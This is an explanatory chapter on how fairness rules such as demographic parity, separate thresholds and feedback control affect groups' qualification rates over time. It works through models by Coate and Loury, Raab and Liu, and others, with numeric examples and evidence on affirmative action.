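A regulator may try to close a gap, whatever its cause, by requiring the institution to accept both groups at the same rate. This rule, called demographic parity, is appealing when a harsh threshold discourages the less qualified group. Coate and Loury asked whether the rule could be temporary. If it leads employers to correctly see the groups as equally qualified, the government can withdraw it and nothing will change. Otherwise, the less qualified group loses its gains as soon as the rule ends.

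### The institution's problem under parity

Let A(t, s) be the share of a group that the institution accepts at threshold t when a share s of the group is qualified:

A(t, s) = s × TPR(t) + (1 − s) × FPR(t).

If a right acceptance gains 1 and a wrong one loses k, the profit per applicant is

P(t, s) = s × TPR(t) − k (1 − s) × FPR(t).

Suppose a minority makes up a share m of the pool and has qualification rate s1, while the majority has rate s2. The institution picks thresholds t1 and t2 to maximize m P(t1, s1) + (1 − m) P(t2, s2), subject to A(t1, s1) = A(t2, s2). The choice is still myopic because the institution takes the qualification rates as given.

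Coate and Loury show that the institution acts as if it received a bonus b for each minority applicant it accepts and paid a tax a for each majority applicant, where mb = (1 − m)a. The thresholds then satisfy

q1(t1) / q0(t1) = [(k − b) / (1 + b)] × (1 − s1) / s1

q1(t2) / q0(t2) = [(k + a) / (1 − a)] × (1 − s2) / s2.

If the minority is less qualified, equalizing acceptance rates lowers its threshold and raises the majority's. The smaller the minority, the more its threshold moves relative to the majority's, because the institution loses less by changing the standard for a few people than for many.

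### A threshold that falls too far

In the earlier example, 10% of each group can qualify for free, 60% at a cost of 0.5, and 30% only at a cost above 1. The majority has settled at a qualification rate of 70% and the minority at 10%. With separate thresholds, the institution accepts 73% of the majority and 6% of the minority.

Now the institution has to accept both groups at the same rate. If the minority is very small, the majority's threshold hardly moves, so the institution must accept about 73% of the minority. The table shows the effects of different thresholds.

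| Minority's threshold | Minority accepted now | Incentive to qualify | Qualified next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (no rule) | 6% | 0.44 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 13% | 0.62 | 70% |
| 0.00 | 23% | 0.68 | 70% |
| −1.00 | 55% | 0.48 | 10% |
| −1.53 (parity) | 73% | 0.29 | 10% |

Equal acceptance rates require the institution to lower its threshold for the minority from 1.10 to −1.53, which is past the peak of the incentive curve and far down the other side. At −1.53 it accepts 99% of qualified minority applicants but also 70% of unqualified ones, so qualifying is worth even less than it was at 1.10. The share of the minority that qualifies stays at 10%, and the institution must keep the threshold at −1.53 to comply. Coate and Loury call such an outcome a patronizing equilibrium. If the regulator withdraws the rule, the threshold returns to 1.10.

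A milder requirement would have worked. Any threshold between about −0.93 and 0.93 raises the incentive above 0.5, which means accepting between 8% and 52% of the minority while only 10% of the group is qualified. After one round at such a threshold, 70% of the minority would be qualified, and the institution would choose to accept 73% of the group. Fang and Moro report a related result from a second 1993 paper by Coate and Loury, in which employers are also prejudiced. In that model, gradually rising targets may be more likely to remove disparities than an immediate demand for proportional representation.

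The patronizing equilibrium has some benefits for the minority. In the example, the chance of acceptance for people who never qualify rises from 2% to 70%. People who could qualify at a cost of 0.5 get an expected benefit of 0.70 by staying unqualified under parity, compared with a net 0.42 from qualifying in the equal outcome. The institution's profit of 0.03 per minority applicant becomes a loss of 0.53. The applicants' gains depend on acceptance being worth as much to an unqualified person as to a qualified one, which is doubtful for a borrower who will default.

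These results also depend on fixed wages. Fang and Moro explain that when firms compete for workers, as in Moro and Norman's model, parity can hurt the group it is meant to help. Workers in the simple job earn the same as the least promising member of their group in the skilled job. When parity lowers the minority's threshold, the least promising minority worker in the skilled job is less likely to be qualified, so pay falls for every minority worker in the simple job. However, parity directly increases the minority's incentive to train, and it may or may not close the gap.

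### When parity does remove the gap

Coate and Loury's condition for success uses the share of a group that the institution accepts once the group has responded to the threshold:

A*(t) = A(t, G(I(t))).

A higher threshold makes acceptance harder at any given qualification rate, which lowers A*. To the right of the incentive curve's peak, it also reduces the number of people who qualify, which lowers A* further, but to the left of the peak more people qualify, and A* may rise. If A* falls as the threshold rises over the whole range, two groups with the same acceptance rate must face the same threshold and therefore have the same qualification rate. The groups are then equally qualified in every equilibrium under parity, and the regulator can safely lift the rule once they reach such an equilibrium.

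In the 10%/70% example, the condition fails. As the threshold rises past −0.93, the middle 60% begin to qualify, and A* jumps from 52% to 82%. An acceptance rate of 73% can therefore occur either at a threshold of −0.42, with 70% qualified, or at −1.53, with 10% qualified.

If costs are spread evenly upward from zero, A* always falls if either the lowest possible score is less than twice as likely for an unqualified person as for a qualified one, or the largest possible incentive is below the average cost. Coate and Loury draw a rough rule from such cases that parity removes stereotypes if scores are weak evidence of who is qualified, or if the average person would not find qualifying worthwhile even at the threshold that gives the largest incentive.

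These conditions are stricter than necessary. The running example, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, meets neither condition, yet A* falls throughout and parity produces equality. Separate thresholds nearly always close the gap for those costs anyway. When Raab and Liu simulated Coate and Loury's model, they had to construct a special distribution of costs to get several self-confirming rates.

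The outcome also depends on the minority's size. In the 10%/70% example, suppose the minority's threshold has already fallen to −0.93. Accepting one more minority applicant would lose the institution about 0.97, while rejecting one more majority applicant would forgo about 0.69. Weighted by group size, the loss from complying by lowering the minority's threshold further is smaller only if the minority is less than about 42% of the pool. If the minority is between 42% and 49%, its threshold stops in the range that encourages people to qualify, the majority's incentive also stays high enough, and both groups end up at 70%.

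With groups of equal size, the institution raises the more qualified group's threshold to 1.07 and lowers the other group's to −0.39. If everyone chooses again each round whether to qualify, the two groups trade places. If only a tenth of each group does, both end up 70% qualified. But if the less qualified group makes up 90% of the pool, both end up 10% qualified. Coate and Loury warn in a footnote that parity can remove a stereotype in this way, by lowering employers' opinion of the better-placed group, which may leave both groups worse off.

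Parity is also most useful where a group's position is worst. If employers believe that nobody in a group is qualified, they accept no one from it, so nobody has a reason to qualify, however large the reward for getting the job. Paying employers to accept members of the group does not help either. A small payment would not cover the loss they expect, and a payment large enough to cover it would lead them to accept everybody, qualified or not. Coate and Loury conclude that affirmative action seems to be the only remedy in this case. In the running example, matching the majority's 73% acceptance rate would raise the group's incentive to qualify from zero to 0.26, enough to persuade anyone who can qualify easily.

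The analysis above treats qualification as a yes-or-no choice. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2018) cites a finding by Joseph Altonji and Rebecca Blank that patronizing equilibria disappear if people can choose how much to invest. Such equilibria are therefore a greater risk for an all-or-nothing credential than for a skill that people acquire by degrees.

### A test that ends up discouraging the minority further

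In the example above, parity fails to raise the minority's qualification rate, but it can also lower that rate. Coate and Loury show this with a test that has three results. Unqualified people never pass, qualified people never fail, and some of each get an unclear result.

Suppose that 30% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people get an unclear result, and that everyone else's result shows correctly whether they are qualified. Acceptance is worth 0.9 to each person, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the group. An employer loses three times as much by accepting an unqualified person as it gains by accepting a qualified one. If the employer rejects people with unclear results, qualifying raises a person's chance of acceptance by 0.7, so the incentive is 0.9 × 0.7 and 63% qualify. If it accepts them, qualifying raises that chance by 0.8, so the incentive is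 0.9 × 0.8 and 72% qualify. The employer gains from accepting people with unclear results only if more than two-thirds of the group is qualified, so each policy leads to a qualification rate that justifies keeping it.

Suppose 63% of the minority and 72% of the majority are qualified, and the minority makes up less than about 5% of the workforce. To equalize acceptance rates, employers accept all minority applicants with unclear test results and 24% of those who fail. Failing now hurts their chances less, so the minority's qualification rate drops to 54%. Employers must then accept more of those who fail, and the rate drops to 44%, then 36%, and eventually settles at 28%. By then, employers accept 61% of minority applicants who fail, and the gap in qualification rates has grown from 9 percentage points to 44.

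An equal outcome at 72% also satisfies the rule but is unstable. If the minority's rate slips slightly below 72%, employers accept a few people who failed, and the rate slips further. In the 10%/70% example, equality at 70% would withstand a small disturbance, and the minority doesn't reach it only because it starts so far behind.

Coate and Loury prove that the problem arises with other tests too. If scores and costs have smooth distributions and A* rises anywhere to the left of the peak, a patronizing equilibrium exists for some range of payoffs, provided the minority is small enough.

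### Parity among people who imitate

Raab and Liu tested parity on communities whose members copy successful neighbours. They used the payoffs of the simulated region described earlier, where an unqualified person who gets a loan appears to do very well. The table shows three rules applied to two towns of equal size that start at 60% and 20% qualified.

| Rule | After one round | Long run |
|---|---|---|
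| Equal acceptance rates | 74% and 12% | 88% and 0% |
| One shared threshold | 62% and 21% | 63% and 22% |
| Separate profit-maximizing thresholds | 50% and 34% | 43% and 43% |

With these payoffs, qualification spreads in a town if its threshold is above 0.03 and declines if it is below. To equalize acceptance rates, the bank sets thresholds of 0.51 for the first town and −0.52 for the second. People in the second town see many unqualified neighbours with loans and stop qualifying. In the end, the bank accepts about 75% of applicants from each town, although almost nobody in the second is qualified. Raab and Liu identify this as Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium. Here it arises even though neither group is a minority.

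The extreme payoffs speed up the collapse but don't determine its direction. An average qualification rate is stable under a shared threshold only if a lower threshold favours the unqualified, because this pulls the rate back down when it rises too high. Under parity, the less qualified town gets the lower threshold. The qualification rates of two equally large towns near that average will therefore diverge if they differ at all.

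Under equalized odds, the bank would instead have to use the shared threshold, which leaves a gap of 41 percentage points. Raab and Liu offer this as a counterexample to relying on equalized odds for long-term fairness. Equalized odds also forbids separate thresholds, the only one of the three rules that closes the gap here. Separate thresholds close it because the less qualified town faces the higher threshold, which makes qualified people there look comparatively successful. This works only because these payoffs have no tipping point. With the payoffs that made 8% a tipping point, a town that started below 8% would fall to zero under its own threshold.

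### Why easier terms for everyone do not help

Another possible remedy is to lower the shared threshold temporarily, which Raab and Liu interpret as a universal subsidy. Suppose the two towns' qualification rates have settled at 63% and 22%, and the bank lowers its threshold by 0.2 for three rounds. Unqualified people now do better than qualified ones, and the rates fall to 46% and 12%. The gap narrows from 41 points to 33, but only because both towns have become less qualified. When the bank returns to its usual threshold, the rates climb back to 63% and 22%.

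Raab and Liu prove that small changes of this kind wear off, and suggest that a large one might have a permanent effect. The constant odds ratio sets a stricter limit, because only one pair of rates has both that ratio and an average of 43%. Once the average recovers, the towns must therefore be back at their original rates. A larger change could have a lasting effect only if it pushed the whole region past a tipping point, and there is no tipping point with these payoffs.

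This obstacle arises only with imitation. In the 10%/70% example, where people instead weigh costs against rewards, one round at a shared threshold of 0 would raise the minority's qualification rate to 70%. The rate would stay there even if the institution then returned to separate thresholds.

### When firms must invest too

Craig and Fryer argue that the models above leave out half the problem. In their model, a firm can pay a fixed cost to become a good workplace for a particular group, for example by offering flexible hours. Workers cannot observe this investment directly, so they decide whether to apply based on a noisy signal of it, just as the firm decides whether to hire based on a noisy score.

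A worker's incentive to qualify is still TPR − FPR multiplied by the value of the job, but that value now depends on how many firms have invested. A firm's incentive to invest in a group is

group's share of workers × rise in applications × profit per applicant.

Low expectations among either employers or workers can therefore keep a group behind. Craig and Fryer imagine that all employers stopped discriminating when the Civil Rights Act passed in 1964, but that Black workers, after long experience, still expected hostile workplaces. If these workers saw no point in qualifying, employers would soon be right to have a low opinion of them.

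Requiring firms to make offers to both groups at the same rate works worse here than in Coate and Loury's model. The rule can no longer help a group in which nobody qualifies, because its members do not apply and firms face no penalty for not hiring non-applicants. With or without the rule, groups of different sizes cannot be fully equal, because a fixed cost is harder to recover from a smaller group.

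Requiring equal acceptance rates can even make firms less welcoming to minority workers. In the running example, parity turned a profit of 0.03 per minority applicant into a loss of 0.53. A firm facing that loss would prefer fewer minority applicants and has no reason to pay for a workplace that attracts them. Craig and Fryer prove that if few minority workers are qualified and few firms have invested in the group, imposing equal offer rates can stop all firms from investing in it, and then no minority workers invest in qualifying either.

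Under a quota on actual hires, a firm can't justify missing the target by saying that nobody applied. Craig and Fryer show that such a quota can eliminate unequal beliefs if workers can see clearly which firms have invested and the scores firms see reveal little about workers. But if no minority workers apply, a firm can meet the quota only by hiring nobody from the majority. If only a few apply, it may have to lower its standard so far that the remaining incentive to qualify disappears.

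Craig and Fryer instead propose insuring both workers and employers. If employers turned down a worker the government judged qualified, the government would offer that worker a job. It would similarly reward employers that had invested. Workers could then qualify without first having to trust employers. As suggestive evidence, Craig and Fryer cite Year Up and Per Scholas, training programmes that involve employers closely. In randomized trials, participants earned about 30% more than the control group, compared with an average gain of 9.3% across 207 other programmes. However, those programmes differ in many other ways, and participants' earnings do not show whether a gap in qualification between groups would close.

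## When being accepted or rejected itself changes qualification

In most of the models so far, a decision affects qualification only through the incentives it creates or the examples it gives to others. Decisions can also change the people who receive them. A borrower who gets a loan may build a good credit history by repaying it or damage their credit by defaulting. New employees learn on the job, and rejected applicants may give up or work harder. A rule requiring equal acceptance rates can lift the less qualified group if acceptance helps people, or hold that group back if acceptance harms them.

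### Several stable rates with identical responses

Mouzannar and colleagues describe these effects with two functions. One, f1, is the share of qualified people who stay qualified until the next round. The other, f0, is the share of unqualified people who become qualified. If a group's current qualification rate is s, its next one is

s′ = s f1 + (1 − s) f0.

Every group has the same f1 and f0, and both depend on how many of the group's qualified members and how many of its unqualified members the institution accepts. The institution can see who is qualified, unlike in the running example, so without a fairness rule it accepts every qualified person and nobody else.

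Suppose 14% of qualified people become unqualified each round. If the institution accepts more than 45% of a group, 21% of the group's unqualified members become qualified, perhaps because many of them know someone who got in and can help. Otherwise only 6% do. A group that starts above 45% then settles at 60% qualified, and one that starts below settles at 30%.

This gap lasts between structurally identical groups even though the institution makes no mistakes. Near-perfect scores removed the trap in Coate and Loury's model, but they do not help here, because the less qualified group's small number of accepted members holds it back.

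### Rejecting the qualified or accepting the unqualified

Demographic parity can take two forms in this model. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified. The institution can accept 30% of each group by rejecting half of the better-off group's qualified members, which Mouzannar and colleagues call under-acceptance. Or it can accept 60% of each group by taking everyone who is qualified and 43% of the worse-off group's unqualified members, which they call over-acceptance.

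The choice depends on group sizes and payoffs. Let g be the better-off group's share of all applicants, and let k again be the loss from a wrong acceptance divided by the gain from a right one. Between 30% and 60%, each extra point of acceptance adds qualified people from the better-off group and unqualified people from the other. This pays if

g > k (1 − g).

If k is 1, the institution over-accepts whenever the better-off group is the majority. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment over-accepts only if the better-off group makes up more than 80% of applicants. The institution here adjusts fully in one direction, whereas with the imperfect scores of the previous section it adjusted both groups' thresholds.

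| Policy | Share of each group accepted at first | Long-run qualification rates |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60% and 30% | 60% and 30% |
| Under-acceptance | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Over-acceptance | 60% and 60% | 60% and 60% |

Under-acceptance closes the gap because the institution accepts the same share of both groups and only qualified people, so f1 and f0 are the same in both. Each round then multiplies the gap by f1 − f0, which is 0.8 in the example. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that under-acceptance equalizes the groups if the institution uses it in every round, if the less qualified group does not start exactly at a tipping point, and if qualified people are always at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified in the next round. However, the less qualified group gets the same treatment as it would without the rule, and the other group falls to its level, so long-run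 qualification never rises.

Over-acceptance does not change how the institution treats the better-off group. If it closes the gap, the less qualified group must have risen to the better-off group's level, so long-run qualification rises or stays the same. But it may fail to close the gap, because the institution now accepts unqualified people from only one of the groups. Suppose that unqualified people in the example are encouraged only by the acceptance of qualified members of their group. Qualified people still make up 30% of the less qualified group, so the group's qualification rate stays at 30%, and the institution keeps accepting 43% of the group's unqualified members. The outcome resembles a patronizing equilibrium, but it does not depend on anyone deciding whether the reward makes qualifying worthwhile.

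### How parity can prevent equality

If the response functions allow only one stable rate, the groups converge without any rule. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that under-acceptance then leads to the same rate, and that the institution makes no more profit along the way and possibly less. Over-acceptance can prevent the groups from converging.

Suppose that each round, 21% of unqualified people become qualified and 14% of qualified people lapse. If acceptance doesn't affect these rates, both groups approach 60% qualified. But suppose qualified people lose motivation when the institution accepts unqualified members of their group, so that an extra 1% of the group's qualified members lapse for every percentage point of the group that is unqualified and accepted. If the better-off group is already at 60% and the other starts at 30%, accepting too many of the second group's members leaves it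 stuck at 35%. It would fall to 35% even if it started at 59%. If the institution accepted only qualified members, the second group would reach 60%.

Over-acceptance can also raise the institution's total profit if it closes the gap quickly enough. The institution loses money on unqualified people now but has more qualified applicants later, so a myopic institution would never choose this policy. If k is 1, total profit rises only if the gap, added up over all rounds, is less than half what it would have been without the rule.

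Mouzannar and colleagues assume that populations change gradually, and they illustrate this with US education. In 1967, 13% of men and 8% of women aged 25 or older had a bachelor's degree. By 2015, women had slightly overtaken men, at 33% to 32%. The gradual version of the model cannot produce this result, because the group that starts behind can at most catch up.

### Leg-up and lack of motivation

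Zhang and colleagues return to an institution that sees only imperfect scores. They describe a group's response with four probabilities, which give the chance that a person will be qualified in the next round:

- after a rejection, for someone who is now unqualified
- after an acceptance, for someone who is now unqualified
- after a rejection, for someone who is now qualified
- after an acceptance, for someone who is now qualified

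They call the effect "leg-up" if acceptance raises the chance for both kinds of people, and "lack of motivation" if it lowers the chance for both. They compare demographic parity with a rule that requires the institution to accept qualified people at the same rate in every group, which is one of the two conditions of equalized odds. The table gives their results for cases with only one equilibrium.

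| How the groups differ | Effect of acceptance | Result of imposing either rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | Groups end up equal, as they would without a rule |
| In their response | Lack of motivation | Gap never narrows and may widen |
| In their response | Leg-up | Gap never widens and may narrow |
| In the scores of unqualified people | Leg-up | Equal acceptance of the qualified narrows the gap; parity narrows or reverses it |

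The last row also requires the institution's gain from a correct acceptance to be large enough relative to its loss from a wrong one. In the second and third rows, both rules lower the less qualified group's threshold relative to the other group's. The resulting acceptances help that group only if being accepted helps people. If the groups have different score distributions but would have ended up equally qualified without either rule, each rule creates a gap.

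The result in the first row depends on having only one equilibrium, so it doesn't show that fairness rules are irrelevant for structurally identical groups. Zhang and colleagues leave cases with several equilibria to future work, but the running example can produce such a case. Suppose an unqualified person has a 2% chance of being qualified in the next round after a rejection and a 42% chance after an acceptance. For a qualified person, the chances are 58% and 98%, so acceptance adds 40 percentage points for everyone. With separate thresholds, one group can stay at 11% qualified while an identical group stays at 89%. The institution accepts only 7% of the first group, so few of its members get the benefit of acceptance.

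If A is the share of a group that the institution accepts, the group's next rate is

s′ = 0.02 + 0.56 s + 0.4 A.

Demographic parity makes A the same in both groups, so each round multiplies the gap by 0.56. It falls from 78 points to 44, then 24, and soon disappears. Both groups end up near 89% if the better-off group is the larger one, and near 11% if it is the smaller one. A shared threshold would also close the gap, but more slowly.

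### Simulated gaps

Zhang and colleagues checked their results in simulations with score curves and payoffs equivalent to those of the running example. They drew nine random sets of probabilities for each effect and let the two groups respond differently. With lack of motivation, both rules widened the gap in all nine cases. In one case, the gap was 18 percentage points without a rule, 21 with equal acceptance of the qualified and 28 with parity. With a leg-up effect, both rules narrowed the gap in all nine cases. In the case with the largest gap, it was 61 points without a rule, 49 with equal acceptance of the qualified and 36 with parity.

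In another nine cases, the groups had the same response but different scores, and being accepted improved people's chances of being qualified later. Parity left a gap of less than 0.2 points in every case. In one of them, the gap was 26 points without a rule and 17 points when qualified people in both groups were accepted at equal rates. If acceptance helps qualified and unqualified people about equally, a group's progress depends mainly on the share of its members the institution accepts. Equal acceptance rates can then nearly remove a gap even when the scores favour one group.

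The results were similar in a simulation with US credit scores, where initial repayment rates were 34% for Black borrowers and 76% for White borrowers. When both groups had the same leg-up response, parity generally equalized their repayment rates, while equal acceptance of the qualified sometimes widened the gap. When Black borrowers had lower chances of becoming or staying qualified, the gap grew. Only the scores and initial rates came from data, and Zhang and colleagues chose the response probabilities, which they describe as extremely hard to measure in practice.

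Their results also provide little information about mixed cases, in which acceptance helps qualified people but harms unqualified ones, or vice versa. In these cases, slight changes in the probabilities can reverse the conclusion.

### Fines that reduce the gap at first and widen it later

Regulators may penalize unequal acceptance rates instead of requiring exact parity. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) studies an institution whose penalty grows with the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Both groups respond to decisions in the same way, and people can have more than two levels of qualification. If everyone has some chance of moving to any level, the groups become equally qualified in the long run without the penalty, but with it the gap may persist and even grow.

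In one example, accepting a person is worth −2, −1 or +2 to the institution. The two groups are the same size, with 60% of the first and 40% of the second at +2, and 10% of each at −1. Accepting people at −1 makes them more likely to fall to −2 and less likely to improve.

Suppose the penalty is 0.7 times the gap in acceptance rates. Each group is half the population, so when the institution narrows the gap by accepting people at −1 from the second group, it loses 0.5 times the reduction in the gap, while the penalty falls by 0.7 times the reduction. Accepting people at −2, or rejecting people at +2 from the first group, would lose it 1 times the reduction. The institution therefore accepts everyone at −1 in the second group, which cuts the acceptance gap from 20 points to 10. But these people now tend to become less qualified, while those at −1 in the first group, whom the institution rejects,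 tend to improve. The acceptance gap then grows to 13 points, and the gap in the share at +2 grows from 20 points to 23. Without the penalty, both gaps would have vanished.

To see how common such cases are, Montaseri and Gohari started a simulation with grades from a dataset on about 20,000 US law students. They counted students with a grade average of at least 3.0 as worth accepting and drew 20 response patterns at random. With a moderate penalty, the acceptance gap ended larger than it began in 7 of the 20. A penalty large enough to force parity at first did not always keep the gap closed, because the population changed. Nobody knows whether real responses resemble random ones, so 7 in 20 is not an estimate for real institutions.

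Montaseri and Gohari also identify conditions under which a gap is less likely to persist. If people move at most one level at a time, and acceptance makes them more likely to rise and less likely to fall, the only state that reproduces itself is one in which the groups are equal. The gap disappeared in all 100 random patterns of this kind. It also disappears under any penalty if people move between levels easily enough. With three levels, it is guaranteed to disappear if every possible move has a probability above one in six.

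Even when acceptance helps a group qualify, a small intervention may have no lasting effect. In Bolte and colleagues' model, workers refer young people for jobs, so hiring more people from a disadvantaged group gives its next generation more contacts and more reason to train. A programme may have to reach a certain size before training becomes worthwhile, at which point its lasting effect may be large. In some situations, a large programme can leave employment rates further apart in a later period, because it also changes how productive referred workers must be for firms to hire them.

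### Does accepting underprepared people help them?

Mouzannar and colleagues connect over-acceptance to a long dispute about US college admissions. According to the mismatch hypothesis, which Richard Sander popularized in 2004, some students admitted through affirmative action would do better at a less selective college. Arcidiacono and Lovenheim's *Affirmative Action and the Quality-Fit Tradeoff* (2015) describes two opposing effects. Selective colleges have more resources and stronger students, which may benefit everyone, but they may also teach at a pace that suits only well-prepared students.

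Arcidiacono and Lovenheim argue that an offer can harm a student, even when the student is free to turn it down, if the college knows more than the student does. A college may know that an applicant is a poor match but make an offer anyway for the sake of diversity. If the applicant judges their chances by how minority students at the college usually perform, they may accept an offer they would decline if they knew what the college knows.

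The mismatch hypothesis is hard to test because students admitted through affirmative action differ from their classmates in preparation. One approach is to study state bans on the practice. Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim (2024), in *The long-run impacts of banning affirmative action in US higher education*, compared people who were under 17 when one of four states introduced a ban with those who were older. After the bans, Hispanic women were 4 percentage points less likely to complete college, and their earnings fell by 8.1%. Effects on men were small. Black men's earnings and employment may have risen, as the hypothesis would predict, but the estimates are imprecise. Results varied between states.

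Other evidence varies with the outcome measured. Antman and colleagues cite a study of the University of California, which found that minority students at the more selective campuses were less likely to complete science degrees than similar students at less selective ones. They also cite a Brazilian study in which minority students who narrowly gained admission through a quota later earned 14% more, although the earnings of other students in the same programmes fell by about as much. According to Brookings' *Are minority students harmed by affirmative action*, students were most likely to graduate if they attended the most selective college that would admit them, however well prepared they were. The Maxwell School's *Lutz study on mismatch and academic performance* links mismatch to lower grades in all racial and ethnic groups but not to lower graduation rates.

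Admission to a selective college seems to help degrees and earnings more often than it harms them, though it may steer some students away from science. This only weakly supports the leg-up case for colleges. Rejected students usually attend another college, so these studies mostly compare more selective colleges with less selective ones, rather than acceptance with rejection. They also follow individual students, whereas the models concern the qualification of the group's next applicants. The evidence does not apply to lending, where borrowers who default may end up worse off than if the lender had rejected them.

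An institution may not be able to tell from its own records which case applies, because it normally observes outcomes only for the people it accepts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that the qualification gap among accepted people can be zero while the groups as a whole remain unequal. For example, an institution that accepted only qualified people would see a 100% success rate in both groups, whether the groups' qualification rates were equal or were 60% and 30%.

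Predicting how rejected people would have done does not fully solve the problem. If r is the share of a group that the institution rejects and e is the average amount by which it overestimates their qualification, then

measured gap = true gap + e1 r1 − e2 r2.

Suppose 60% of the first group and 30% of the second are qualified. The institution rejects 40% of the first group and 70% of the second, and in both groups it overestimates the qualification rate among rejected people by 10 percentage points. It would then measure a gap of 27 points instead of 30. If a parity rule made the rejection rates equal, these errors would cancel out, and the measured gap would grow by 3 points even if nobody's qualification had changed.

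## Interventions designed for the long run

Rules based only on the current round can preserve a gap or even create one. Other remedies take into account how people will respond. They differ in who bears the burden and in whether the gain lasts after the intervention ends. Those already discussed include subsidizing the cost of qualifying, giving each group its own classifier, and imposing short, drastic hiring requirements on employers that learn from the people they hire.

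### Adjusting thresholds as the gap closes

Raab and Liu propose a remedy for their region of isolated communities, where people copy successful neighbours and a shared threshold preserves the gap. They call it feedback control. Each round, the bank starts from its usual shared threshold and shifts it slightly for each community, by an amount that depends on the current gap. For two communities with population shares m1 and m2 and qualification rates s1 and s2, the shifts are

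change in t1 = −ε m2 (s1 − s2) / [s1 (1 − s1)]

change in t2 = +ε m1 (s1 − s2) / [s2 (1 − s2)],

where ε is a small number that sets the strength of the intervention. Imitation is slow in a community where nearly everyone behaves alike, and dividing by s(1 − s) compensates for that. The population shares balance the two shifts so that the average qualification rate stays where it is.

If the first community is ahead, its threshold falls and the other community's rises. The less qualified group therefore faces the stricter standard, the reverse of what demographic parity requires. This approach works because the simulated region's stable threshold, 0.03, is well below the point where qualifying has the greatest advantage over not qualifying, so raising the threshold makes qualified people look more successful.

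The table starts from the two equal towns that had settled at 63% and 22% qualified. It compares one round of feedback control, with ε = 0.1, with the alternatives.

| Rule | Thresholds (Town A, Town B) | Accepted (Town A, Town B) | Gap one round later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 0.03, 0.03 | 58%, 30% | 41 points |
| Feedback control | −0.06, 0.15 | 61%, 28% | 36 points |
| Feedback control plus uniform subsidy | −0.18, 0.03 | 63%, 30% | 35 points |
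| Separate profit-maximizing thresholds | −0.39, 0.51 | 68%, 21% | 17 points |

Under feedback control, the gap halves in about five rounds. The shifts shrink with the gap, and both towns end up at 43% under a shared threshold. Even if the bank stopped after five rounds, the reduction would last. The gap would stay near 21 points because a shared threshold preserves the existing odds ratio.

Town B's acceptance rate drops from 30% to 28% in the first round before eventually reaching 44%. The bank also violates equalized odds to the disadvantage of the town it is trying to help, accepting 80% of qualified applicants from Town B and 85% of those from Town A. Raab and Liu describe such violations as small, since their size depends on ε, and they fade as the gap closes. But a bank would have to explain to qualified people in the worse-off town why it was rejecting them for their neighbours' benefit.

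Feedback control redistributes qualification between the towns but holds the average constant. Town A's qualification rate later falls from 63% to 43% and stays there, while Town B's rises by about as much. The bank's profit ends up where it started, because the bank accepts as many qualified and as many unqualified people overall as before.

Raab and Liu suggest combining feedback control with a uniform subsidy, which lowers the threshold for everyone, so that the bank rejects nobody it would have accepted under the shared rule. In the example, the bank would lower both thresholds by a further 0.12, to the ordinary 0.03 for Town B and to −0.18 for Town A. This protects Town B's applicants in the first round but removes their extra reason to qualify. Town B stays at 22%, and the gap narrows only because Town A falls to 57%. Town B starts to improve a round later, when the bank sees that the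 region is less qualified and raises its ordinary threshold to 0.09. The bank still rejects nobody whom the shared rule would accept, but that rule is now stricter. The regional average dips to about 39% before it recovers.

A larger difficulty is choosing the direction of the intervention. In one of the additional simulations, the only balancing average is unstable, and Raab and Liu have to reverse the sign of ε. The same reversal applies to the trap in Coate and Loury's model, where a stricter standard would further weaken the less qualified group's incentive. The formula uses only group sizes and qualification rates, but choosing its sign requires knowing how people respond. The rates are also hard to measure among applicants the bank has rejected.

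### Letting each group have its own threshold

Setting a separate profit-maximizing threshold for each town also brings both to 43%. This works in the same direction as feedback control, but more strongly. It needs no planner, because the bank would choose these thresholds itself if the law allowed it. Once the towns are equal, the two thresholds are the same, and the bank could return to a group-blind rule without reopening the gap. However, Town B's acceptance rate initially drops more sharply than under feedback control, from 30% to 21%.

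If there is also a tipping point, separate thresholds can do worse than a shared one. In another of Raab and Liu's simulations, k is 1. An unqualified person's payoff is 0.5 if the bank rejects them and 1.5 if it accepts them, while a qualified person's is 0.1 if rejected and 1.0 if accepted. The stable average is near 87%, and the tipping point is near 10%.

Suppose two equal towns start with 20% and 5% of residents qualified. With separate thresholds, the first town rises to 87%. The second faces a threshold of 1.47, at which the bank accepts only a third of the qualified, and it falls to zero. With a shared threshold, the pooled rate of 12.5% is above the tipping point, so both towns rise, settling at about 95% and 79%. The final gap is 16 points with the shared threshold and 87 with separate ones. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the worse-off group is above its tipping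 point before giving it a separate threshold.

### Parity at the point of entry

Parity can backfire when it applies to the decision that is supposed to reward qualification. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) proposes applying it one step earlier. In the paper's model, workers start in a temporary labour market, such as entry-level jobs, and later move to a permanent one. Firms must fill the temporary jobs in proportion to each group's share of the population but may hire as they like in the permanent market.

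The plan works through group reputation, which is the share of all members of a group who have recently done well in skilled jobs. Hu and Chen assume that a better reputation makes it cheaper for the group's next generation to invest in education. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, so any difference in costs between the groups comes from the past.

1. Workers see what level of education firms require from their group, and those who can afford it invest exactly that much.
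2. Firms fill the temporary jobs. To satisfy parity, they require less education from the group with the worse reputation, whose costs are higher.
3. Workers choose high or low effort on the job. Effort makes a good outcome more likely, and qualified people find it less costly.
4. In the permanent market, firms hire only workers whose record of good outcomes is close to what steady high effort would produce.
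5. The results update each group's reputation, and with it the next generation's costs.

Parity ensures that the entrants from both groups have the same distribution of ability. The disadvantaged group's entrants are less likely to be qualified, because they invested less, but effort partly makes up for that. Suppose high effort leads to a good outcome 90% of the time, while low effort does so 60% of the time for qualified workers and 30% for unqualified ones. If 30% of the qualified and 60% of the unqualified make a low effort, good outcomes occur 81% of the time among the qualified and 54% among the unqualified. A 20-point gap in qualification then produces only a 5.4-point gap in good outcomes. The smaller gap in outcomes narrows the gap in reputation, which narrows the gap in the next generation's costs.

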